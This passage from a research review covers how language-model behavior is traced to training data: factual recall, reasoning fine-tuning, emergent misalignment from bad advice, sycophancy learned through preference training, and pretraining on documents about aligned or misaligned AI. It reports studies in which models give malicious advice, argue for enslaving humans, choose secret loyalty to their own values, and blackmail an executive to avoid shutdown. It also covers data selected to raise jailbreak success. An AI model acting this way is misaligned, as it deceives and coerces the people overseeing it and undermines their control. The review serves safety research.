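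The results for known and unknown facts suggest that repetition explains only part of the gap between TrackStar's selections and Wikipedia sentences that state the fact. For facts the 8-billion-parameter model already got right, the Wikipedia sentences raised the fact's probability by 0.32 points, less than half the 0.69 points for TrackStar's selections. For facts it got wrong, the figures were 1.10 and 1.42. Direct statements therefore come much closer to TrackStar's selections, proportionally, when the model still has the fact to learn, but they still have a smaller effect.

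The gap also narrows as models improve. TrackStar gave sentences that state the fact a higher rank in larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on text that contains the fact. The 2024 answer search suggested the opposite trend, but Chang and colleagues' result is better evidence because they used the same facts for every model size.

Tail-patching also gives a rough measure of concentration that doesn't depend on the size of influence scores. On Wikipedia, the top-ranked sentence raised the probability by 1.90 points on average, compared with 1.18 for the top five and 0.90 for the top ten. These averages imply about 0.62 for ranks six to ten, so the top sentence had about three times the effect of the average sentence in that range. If the effects add, it accounted for only about a fifth of the top ten's combined effect. The paper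 reports no such figures for reasoning.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages state the fact, and another 40% or so match at least part of one name. Across all facts, 62% of the top passages contain at least part of the answer. These passages may simply make the model more likely to guess that answer in general.

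For the prompt that Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of Addis Ababa, the top passage is about another Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have learned nothing about Shumye and based its answer on his name. For the claim that a Dutch writer's native language was Dutch, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports the answer without stating it. For "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney", the top passage mentions neither Disneyland nor Walt Disney, but it contains the same relation, since it describes Gerlaw City as named after Robert Gerlaw.

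Some results are noise, such as the top passage for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertises a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can rank high because many slightly relevant tokens add up. Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a 2026 test with 25 invented facts. When they added distractors, no attribution method that scored whole documents found more than 30% of the true sources, while BM25 found all of them.

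Statements of the fact become rarer again for the most common facts, those whose names occur together in at least 10,000 passages. Some of these prompts are ambiguous, and pages that repeat a well-known fact also tend to get low scores. Word order could also matter for any fact, because a 2023 study found that a sentence with the answer first does little to teach a model the version with the answer last.

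The team also traced answers marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because it was actually right. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the dataset expected "comedian". For most of the real errors, the passages matched only part of the question, which is consistent with the model guessing.

Chang and colleagues also reported TrackStar's results for other tasks. For 2,000 sums such as "5+5=", the top passages generally contained arithmetic, and for 1,492 word problems they contained mathematical operations and similar problems. These passages resemble the procedural documents reported in 2024. But the model solved only 9.7% of the sums and 1.6% of the word problems, and the team traced the correct answers rather than the model's own. The results therefore show which text would push the model toward the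 right answer, but not how a model that can calculate does it.

The model chose the right ending around 80% of the time on two tests of commonsense reasoning, one about everyday causes and one about physical tasks. These tests would make a better comparison with factual questions. The team released the passages for both tests but did not analyze what the passages contain or how much they overlap between questions.

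### Removing the statements

Retraining a model can show whether it needs direct statements of a fact to learn it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained OLMo 2 models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They identified facts that the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models had just learned, went back to the previous version of each model, and repeated that stretch of training with some documents replaced.

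Replacing every document that mentioned both entities of a fact, such as Paris and France, lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity prevented the models from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

This suggests that pages with only one of the names help to teach a fact, as the partial matches in C4 would imply. However, removing all mentions meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for removing joint mentions. The team also did not change the data the models had seen earlier, so some of the knowledge that survived may have come from joint mentions there.

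When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that BM25 ranked highest for a set of science questions and retrained the smaller model, its accuracy fell from 90% to 48%, where guessing would give 25%. Documents that share words with a question can thus have a large effect as a group, even if training the finished model on one more copy of any of them would barely change it, as in the tail-patch results.

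The 2026 evaluation by Sindlinger and colleagues connects retraining to influence scores. They used facts that a small model had learned from Wikipedia, rather than planting facts in the training data. They removed every sentence that named both entities in a fact, plus sentences that named only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, and trained a second model on the remaining text. If the second model failed on a fact, they knew that the removed sentences had mattered.

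The filtered model still got most of the facts that the full model had right. The full model got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, or about 660, and a fact counted only if the model chose the right answer under all three wordings. The filtered model failed on 261 of these, so it got about 400 right without the sentences that should have taught them. Random guessing would get almost none right under this rule. The filter probably missed some statements, such as those that use a pronoun for one of the names, and frequent names stayed in the data. But the result fits the evidence from C4 that models can often arrive at a fact from indirect associations.

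The researchers then tested whether influence scores could find the removed sentences for the 261 facts that did depend on them. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, at most 26% named both entities with any of the three methods. On a second corpus, the best figure was 35%. For one grammatical construction, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", the best figure was 86%. TrackStar did best on facts and K-FAC on grammar.

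These figures probably understate how well the scores work. The team had removed many sentences with only one of the names, but counted a sentence as a success only if it contained both names, so some of the apparent failures may have been real sources. The models were also small, and the team trained each one only once.

Searching the top documents for the answer to a factual question therefore captures only part of where the answer came from. The 55% and 30% figures from 2024 show how often a document that stated the answer directly ranked high. They do not show that the model guessed or reasoned in the remaining cases, and they are weak evidence about concentration, because a fact could depend on a handful of indirect documents or on thousands.

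### Tracing mathematics and code to worked reasoning

Developers now teach models to reason partly by fine-tuning them on chains of thought, which are written-out solutions that usually come from a stronger model. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used EK-FAC to trace reasoning to these examples. They estimated how each example affected the average log-probability of the correct answers to 100 problems that the model had solved, rather than its effect on a single query.

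The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mathematics and programming examples with short solutions. The most influential examples for school mathematics were mostly mathematical, but programming examples also contributed, and mathematics examples helped with programming. Harder mathematics problems had more influence on both. Mathematics problems with explicit unknowns such as x, or with formal notation, influenced programming more than conversational word problems did.

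Next, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. Difficult mathematics and programming examples had the most influence on mathematics, while easy programming examples had the most influence on programming. To test this, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, without changing the size of the dataset. They also tried the reverse.

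| Training data for the 7B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

The improvement on AIME, a school mathematics competition, comes from only a few questions. Each year's AIME has 30, so going from 10% to 20% means solving six instead of three. The reversed mix also beat the original on both AIME tests, although the scores predicted it would do worse. On a 14-billion-parameter model, both new mixes scored 23.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 13.3% for the original. The programming results follow the prediction more closely, but the recommended mix gained only 1.5 points on the smaller model and 0.2 on the larger.

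The team also examined parts of each example. Many chains of thought include a search for another approach after the right answer, which other researchers had dismissed as overthinking. Removing these sentences from one example lowered its estimated influence. When the team removed them from the whole dataset and trained again, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. These drops support the influence estimate, though the model also had less text to learn from.

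The team looked at the most influential 5% of tokens in the 100 most influential examples. In mathematics, these were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In programming, they were mostly headings, code-block markers and function definitions. Openings such as "Okay, so I" also scored high.

### Whether this supports shared procedures

Ruis and colleagues found evidence for shared procedures only within a task, so they wondered whether some kinds of data, such as code, could teach a model several tasks at once. Programming examples do influence mathematics, and mathematics examples influence programming, which suggests that some kinds can. Hard problems may teach ways of organizing a solution that are useful in both.

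A shared style could also produce this result. The long chains of thought all came from one model, so a programming example might help with mathematics because both begin with "Okay, so I" and use "Wait" before a correction. These words can mark a real step in an argument, but they are not procedures in the way that a formula for a slope is. The short solutions are better evidence on this point because the mathematics and programming examples came from different datasets, though shared formal notation could still explain the result.

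Kou and colleagues averaged over 100 problems before scoring the examples, so the scores can't distinguish an example that helps a little with every problem from one that helps a lot with a few. Scoring each problem separately would make it possible to correlate influence across queries, as in the 2024 study. The paper also doesn't report the share of total influence held by the top-ranked examples, so it can't show whether a few chains of thought account for most of it.

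An experiment with planted data gives clearer evidence that models can generalize from a small source. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers replaced 0.09% of the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with artificial mathematics problems. The model then solved problems more complex than any of these, including one that takes 11 steps, though its accuracy fell quickly as the problems became harder. A model can therefore learn a method from a very small part of its training data, and that part can influence its answers to many new problems.

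### No replication on open data

No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison of facts and reasoning on a model with open training data. The evidence for the steeper rankings for reasoning, the lower influence per nat and the high correlations between slope queries still comes from two models from one company, and other researchers cannot scan the models' pretraining data.

Some studies of open corpora compare the two kinds of task, but without influence scores. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) relates the Pythia models' performance on factual questions, mathematics and translation to how often matching phrases occur in their training data. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts factual and mathematical questions by whether their content was in OLMo 2's training data. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80% to 83% of questions about facts in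 its training data and about 44% of those about later events. Part of that gap is due to how the questions were selected, because the team dropped every question about later events that any of three models could answer without being given options. Such studies can show that factual answers depend on exposure in training, but not how many documents each answer depends on.

The closest thing to a replication is the C4 scan, which covers both facts and arithmetic on one model. Its data are public, so anyone could check how often the same passages rank high for different sums and for different facts. But the comparison would be unfair, because TrackStar suppressed the directions that fact queries share and did not do the same for arithmetic. That alone would make the lists of top passages for facts overlap less. A fair test would apply the same correction to both, keep the size of each score,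 and choose a model that can do the sums.

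## Tracing a harmful persona to fine-tuning examples, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can deliberately create a harmful persona by fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples. They can then directly test estimates of the examples' influence on the model's behavior by leaving some out, training again and seeing what changes. This takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code written for users who had not asked for it. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then gave malicious advice and argued for enslaving humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. Fine-tuning on wrong medical, legal or financial advice also caused it, but fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, did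 not.

According to the leading explanation, the model learned in pretraining to represent harmful characters, and the narrow fine-tuning examples strengthen these representations. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this by adding a single feature to a model's activations while it wrote. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Under this explanation, the harmful examples could all strengthen the persona equally, or a few could account for most of the effect.

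### A gradient for misaligned behavior

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied this question with three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. For each dataset, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each. Some questions invited harmful advice, such as what to do about a pan of burning oil. Others were further from the training data, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each reply from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), and replies below 3 counted as misaligned.

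To trace this behavior to training examples, the team needed a query gradient that represents misalignment in general instead of one particular reply. They combined the gradients of many replies, weighting each by how its score differed from the average for the same question. In simplified form, the combined gradient is

$$
g \;=\; \sum_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\bar{s}_q - s_{q,i}\right)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(c_{q,i}\mid q)
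$$

where c is a reply to question q, s is its score and s̄ is the average score for that question. If two replies score 1 and 7, their average is 4, so the first gets a weight of +3 and the second a weight of −3. Features that both replies share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel out.

A training example has high influence if its gradient agrees with g. The team measured agreement with both EK-FAC and plain cosine similarity, which ignores curvature and the size of the gradients. The two methods gave similar results, though EK-FAC did slightly better.

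To check the rankings, the researchers retrained the model 12 times on each filtered dataset, using every combination of four random initializations and three data orders. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies. WildGuard labels all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence in that label.

### Removing a fifth of the examples

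Before fine-tuning, fewer than 5% of OLMo's replies were misaligned. The results for career advice were:

| Training data | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | About 45% |
| Without a random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Without the most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Without the 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
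| Without the 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

If every example contributed equally and their effects were additive, removing any fifth of them would cancel a fifth of the increase and leave a rate of about 37%. But removing a random fifth had almost no effect, and removing even the most influential fifth left the rate above that level. The remaining examples must have largely made up for the missing ones.

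More surprisingly, removing the least influential fifth raised the rate by almost ten points. A model trained only on these examples still becomes misaligned, but they seem to dilute the effect of stronger examples when a model trains on both. The results were similar when the team repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, so the length of training doesn't explain the increase.

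### Training on a small part of the data

Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on the full dataset. Choosing the 5% deliberately could raise the misalignment rate to 60% or hold it to 20%.

The team also sorted the examples by influence, divided them into tenths and trained separate models on each tenth. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. In between, the rate mostly fell as influence fell, so the scores distinguish between examples throughout the ranking, not only at the extremes.

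Training once on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect, but in batches of 16 that is only about four training steps, compared with about 369 for the full dataset. When the team matched the number of steps by showing the model each example about a hundred times, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate.

The examples differ greatly in strength, but many different subsets are enough to produce the persona. The amount of misalignment depended on which fifth of the examples the team removed and which tenth it kept, so the examples don't all contribute equally. But the misalignment doesn't depend on just a few of them, because the model was still about 40% misaligned without the most influential fifth, which includes the top 59 examples.

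The result for the top 1% is therefore not a top share. A random 5% restores the full effect, so each of 20 separate random subsets would probably do so, and their "shares" would add up to 2,000%. This is an extreme case of a group's effect differing from the sum of its members' effects. Paulo and colleagues don't report top shares or influence per nat, so we can't compare their results directly with those for facts and reasoning.

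### One ranking for many questions

The influential examples affected many kinds of question. The team divided the 44 questions into everyday advice, safety, and persona and worldview. A ranking based on one group predicted the effects of filtering on the other groups reasonably well, though it was slightly better at predicting them for its own group. A ranking computed from only 22 of the questions worked about as well as one computed from all 44.

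This resembles the correlations between slope queries in 2024, where the same documents influenced many calculations, but here retraining supports the estimates. However, the training examples all show a similar fault, so they are unlikely to affect one group of questions and not another.

The rankings also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. All became misaligned, and for each one, removing the most influential fifth of the fine-tuning examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and it was sometimes negative for careers and education.

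Chance differences between training runs can't explain most of this disagreement, because scores from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. The 2024 comparison of two model sizes didn't include this check. The new figures suggest that models can truly differ in which examples influence them, at least in fine-tuning.

Rankings from other models still helped filter OLMo's training data, but less than OLMo's own ranking did. Rankings from models in the same family were not clearly more similar than rankings from models in different families.

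### What makes an example influential

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples have more influence than others. Neither an example's length nor the model's loss on it predicted much of its influence. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influence correlated moderately with overconfidence and wrongness, but selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did.

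The published career examples fit this partial pattern. One of the most influential recommends a typewriting certificate to a paralegal who wants to work in software. Another tells someone to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not absurd. Seven of the ten most influential examples tell the user to do just one thing, using words such as "solely" or "exclusively", compared with one of the ten least influential. Twenty examples are too few to establish a cause.

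Influential examples may simply be better at teaching the narrow fault. When the team trained on only the least influential fifth of the examples, misalignment within the training domain fell from about 95% to just under 80%, so the narrow effect weakened along with the broad one.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that these two effects are closely linked. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured how often the same behavior appeared in others. With Φ as the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, the rates followed an approximately straight line:

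$$
\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate in other domain}) \;\approx\; \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate in training domain})
$$

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of data mostly moved a model along the same line. For OLMo 3 7B trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, the slope β was 0.82. If the same slope applied to career advice, a fall from 95% to 80% in the training domain would lower broad misalignment from 45% to about 22%. That drop is about as large as the gap between a random tenth and the least influential tenth. But when the same model was trained on extreme sports and tested on medical advice, β was only 0.16. With that slope, broad misalignment would fall only from 45% to 40%.

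It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between examples comes from stronger learning of the narrow fault. A better test would train one model on high-influence examples and another on low-influence examples until the narrow fault was equally common in both, then compare their broad misalignment. Any remaining difference would show that some examples are especially likely to spread the persona.

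### Influence on a concept

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) studied "evil" and sycophantic behavior in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sycophantic model flatters or agrees with users when it shouldn't. The four training sets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics, and half of each set was benign.

Because ordinary influence scores can reflect a reply's topic more than the trait it shows, Kowal and colleagues traced how strongly a reply activates a direction inside the model that represents the trait. If v is that direction and a(x) is the model's activations on reply x, the score is

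$$
\text{score}_v(d) \;\propto\; \nabla_\theta\,\big(v^{\top}a(x)\big)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(d)
$$

Concept Influence changes only the query gradient in the usual influence-function formula. One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

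In the filtering experiments, this method separated harmful examples from benign ones better than ordinary influence functions did for both traits. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model much more "evil" than training on the whole set. With insecure code, the "evil" score on a 100-point scale was near 1 for the full set, and a summary of *Concept Influence* puts it at about 10 for the selected subset.

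This result is weaker evidence than the experiments on pure bad advice that some harmful examples have more influence than others. Half the original data was benign, so a good ranking raises the proportion of harmful examples in the selected data from 50% to nearly 100%. That could increase the trait even if every harmful example were equally influential.

Paulo and colleagues compared WildGuard and EK-FAC on a mixture of good and bad career advice. WildGuard ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the top fifth of examples ranked by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, although it removed fewer bad examples.

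Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), provide similar evidence from 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 benign conversations. They removed 6,000 examples in different ways and trained again:

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.9% |
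| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier on activations) | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each example | 163 | 0% |

The activation-based method left more risky examples than EK-FAC did, but only half as much misalignment. The examples it removed were probably more influential, though chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap. The table also shows that the data is redundant, since about two thirds of the misalignment remained after EK-FAC had removed 71% of the risky examples.

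### Traits learned from ordinary post-training data

In these experiments, the researchers knew which examples were harmful. Developers' own training data is more varied, and its effects may be unintended. Many developers use preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes replies like the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

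In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced a harmful behavior that OLMo 2 7B acquired during DPO. The model often complied with a harmful request if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They measured how the model's activations differed between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected replies differed in the same way.

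In the best-matching pairs, the preferred reply complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs (8%) reduced the behavior by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs reduced it by 78%. The influence was therefore concentrated enough for a filter to remove much of it, but it was still spread over many pairs.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, applied the same method to OLMo 3 7B but got the opposite result. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, objected to its answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. Removing the 60,000 top-ranked pairs from the roughly 260,000 in the dataset did not reduce the rate.

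OLMo 2's preference data demonstrates the behavior, with many pairs that reward compliance with questionable requests. In OLMo 3's preference data, by contrast, Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in which a user corrects a fact, and none in which the assistant wrongly gives way. Preferred replies there were no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user.

The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote the replies. For nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies reduced the rate to 0.6%, below the level before DPO. Small differences in the two models' writing apparently pass on the trait even when a reply has nothing to do with agreement.

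Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 random pairs from this part of the data to reach the usual level of sycophancy. This alone doesn't prove that the influence is diffuse, because 75,000 of 125,000 pairs would include about 60% of any pairs that were mainly responsible. Stronger evidence of diffuse influence is that 25,000 pairs selected to increase sycophancy had no more effect than 25,000 random ones under the original training settings, and the difference was less than three points under other settings. Both this selection method and the filter might still have missed the pairs that matter.

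Human preferences may also encourage agreement, but only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected replies in three datasets of human choices. The more agreeable reply was preferred more often than it was rejected, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset but −2.3 in another. The comparison doesn't measure how much sycophancy a model would learn from this data.

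### Examples that look harmless

Other experiments used sets of instructions and answers instead of preference pairs. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) first checked whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful replies it causes. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the replies. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%.

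They then applied the method to Tulu 3, a fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of one automated attack on the models' safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for OLMo. Removing the same number of examples, chosen by a language model based on their content, barely helped. The examples removed by gradient matching included failed attempts to run code and simple arithmetic stories, which look harmless.

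Reddy and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues used gradients to select 100 harmless-looking examples. Fine-tuning on these raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. As with the bad advice, a small selected set can have a large effect on its own, while removing a much larger set from the full data brings only a partial improvement.

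Filtering the fine-tuning data failed for most of the ordinary assistant behaviors that Rosser and Lee studied. They fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods and removed the top 10% or 25%. This was clearly better than removing random examples only for refusals of harmful requests.

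Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less. The model also did not use less bold text after the researchers deleted all bold formatting from the training data. Training on programming problems alone brought out, to some extent, every behavior except refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviors as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant replies brings this character out. If so, the influential documents would be in the earlier training data, where the filter could not remove them.

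### From bad advice to a pretraining corpus

The results on bad advice don't show how concentrated the influence on a persona is in pretraining. All 5,900 examples teach the same fault, so the dataset is redundant by design. Whichever fifth Paulo and colleagues removed, 4,720 examples of that fault remained.

In a pretraining corpus, examples of a behavior can be much rarer. Suppose 1,000 documents out of 100 million show a machine resisting shutdown. A random 5% of the corpus would contain only about 50 of them, so it might not teach the behavior as well as the full corpus. Removing the most influential 1% could remove all 1,000 and eliminate the behavior. Both results would be the reverse of those for bad advice. However, the behavior might survive the removal because many other documents support it indirectly.

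Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 persona features that can cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic opinion pieces. Those for the villain and domination features covered a few topics, while those for sarcasm and other rhetorical styles covered many. The ranking shows which text activates the features, but not which documents caused the model to learn them. The researchers also had to use a public corpus because the models' pretraining data is secret.

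The researchers then fine-tuned three models on highly ranked documents, which they had cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts. The most misaligned model gave misaligned replies 4.6% of the time and incoherent replies 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised the highest misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. When the same model was fine-tuned on questions and answers based on random documents, the rate was 4.0%.

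The documents' content therefore mattered mainly when it took the form of an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such examples may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. If so, even a perfect ranking of fine-tuning examples would show only which ones brought the persona out. To learn which documents created it, researchers would have to add or remove documents during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do.

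## Changing what pretraining says about AI, 2026

In 2026, several teams added documents about AI to pretraining, or removed them, and compared how often models trained with and without them chose harmful actions. An influence scan estimates each document's contribution to one reply, but these experiments measure the effect of a whole class of documents. Because this effect is measured directly rather than summed from individual estimates, it includes the effects of any redundancy among the documents and any abrupt changes during training. But a single number for the whole class doesn't show which documents mattered, so it gives neither a top share nor an influence per nat.

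### Four models with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a last stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality text. The models differed only in what this text contained about AI:

- One model trained on the ordinary text.
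- For another, the team removed text about AI with a blocklist and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It included HAL 9000, the computer in the top-ranked document for the 2023 shutdown query.
- The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs make either misaligned or aligned choices.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on AI-safety blogs, podcasts and a textbook. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers it two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either share its developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

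Language models wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of these questions. Each question has about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include news articles, research papers and science fiction, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The full set of 14.9 million documents contains about 11 billion tokens. The team wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, to test whether the effect would extend to them.

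| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| 1% misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| 1% aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns such a model into an assistant, shrank the gap between the model with aligned documents and the one with ordinary text from 36 percentage points to 22. All four models went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO.

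The 45% for ordinary text is harder to interpret than the 9%. A model that picks at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picks the first option, because the team asked every question with the options in both orders. The model with ordinary text had the strongest bias toward one position, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect a poor grasp of the questions rather than an expectation that AIs misbehave. The team also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the smaller gaps.

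Oddly, the model trained with added misaligned documents made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text (last column). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

This did not happen when the documents came late in training. After midtraining, the team trained the ordinary-text model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. These documents made up only about 0.1% of the model's total training text, yet misaligned ones raised the rate of misaligned choices to 74%, which fell to 46% after post-training. Aligned ones lowered the rate to 1%, which rose to 15% after post-training. For these questions, half a billion tokens of aligned documents at the end worked almost as well as 5.5 billion spread throughout training.

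### How far the effect extends

The textbook questions have the same format as the others and cover similar risks, so they are a fairly easy test of whether the effect generalizes. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model developed emergent misalignment, and the aligned documents did not consistently protect against it.

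OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same synthetic documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. None received safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

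On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In chat tests, which covered topics such as deception, blackmail and harmful advice, the copies given either kind of document usually had similar scores, at or above those of the copy given neither. On tasks where the model could cheat or conceal its actions, the three copies had about the same average score.

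If text about misbehaving AIs improves behavior as much as text about well-behaved ones, the effect can't come from imitating the characters. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents make alignment more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behavior faster in later training. High influence scores can also reflect a document's topic rather than the disposition it shows, and comparing documents that share a topic but show opposite dispositions helps to separate the two. Disposition mattered in the multiple-choice tests, but in most of the chat tests only the topic seems to have mattered.

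### Blackmail and stories about AI

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI with access to a company's email discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4, sometimes threatened to expose the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behavior at Anthropic:

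- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had rewarded such behavior by accident.
- The behavior was a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had left a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chats, so when Claude had to act by itself with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

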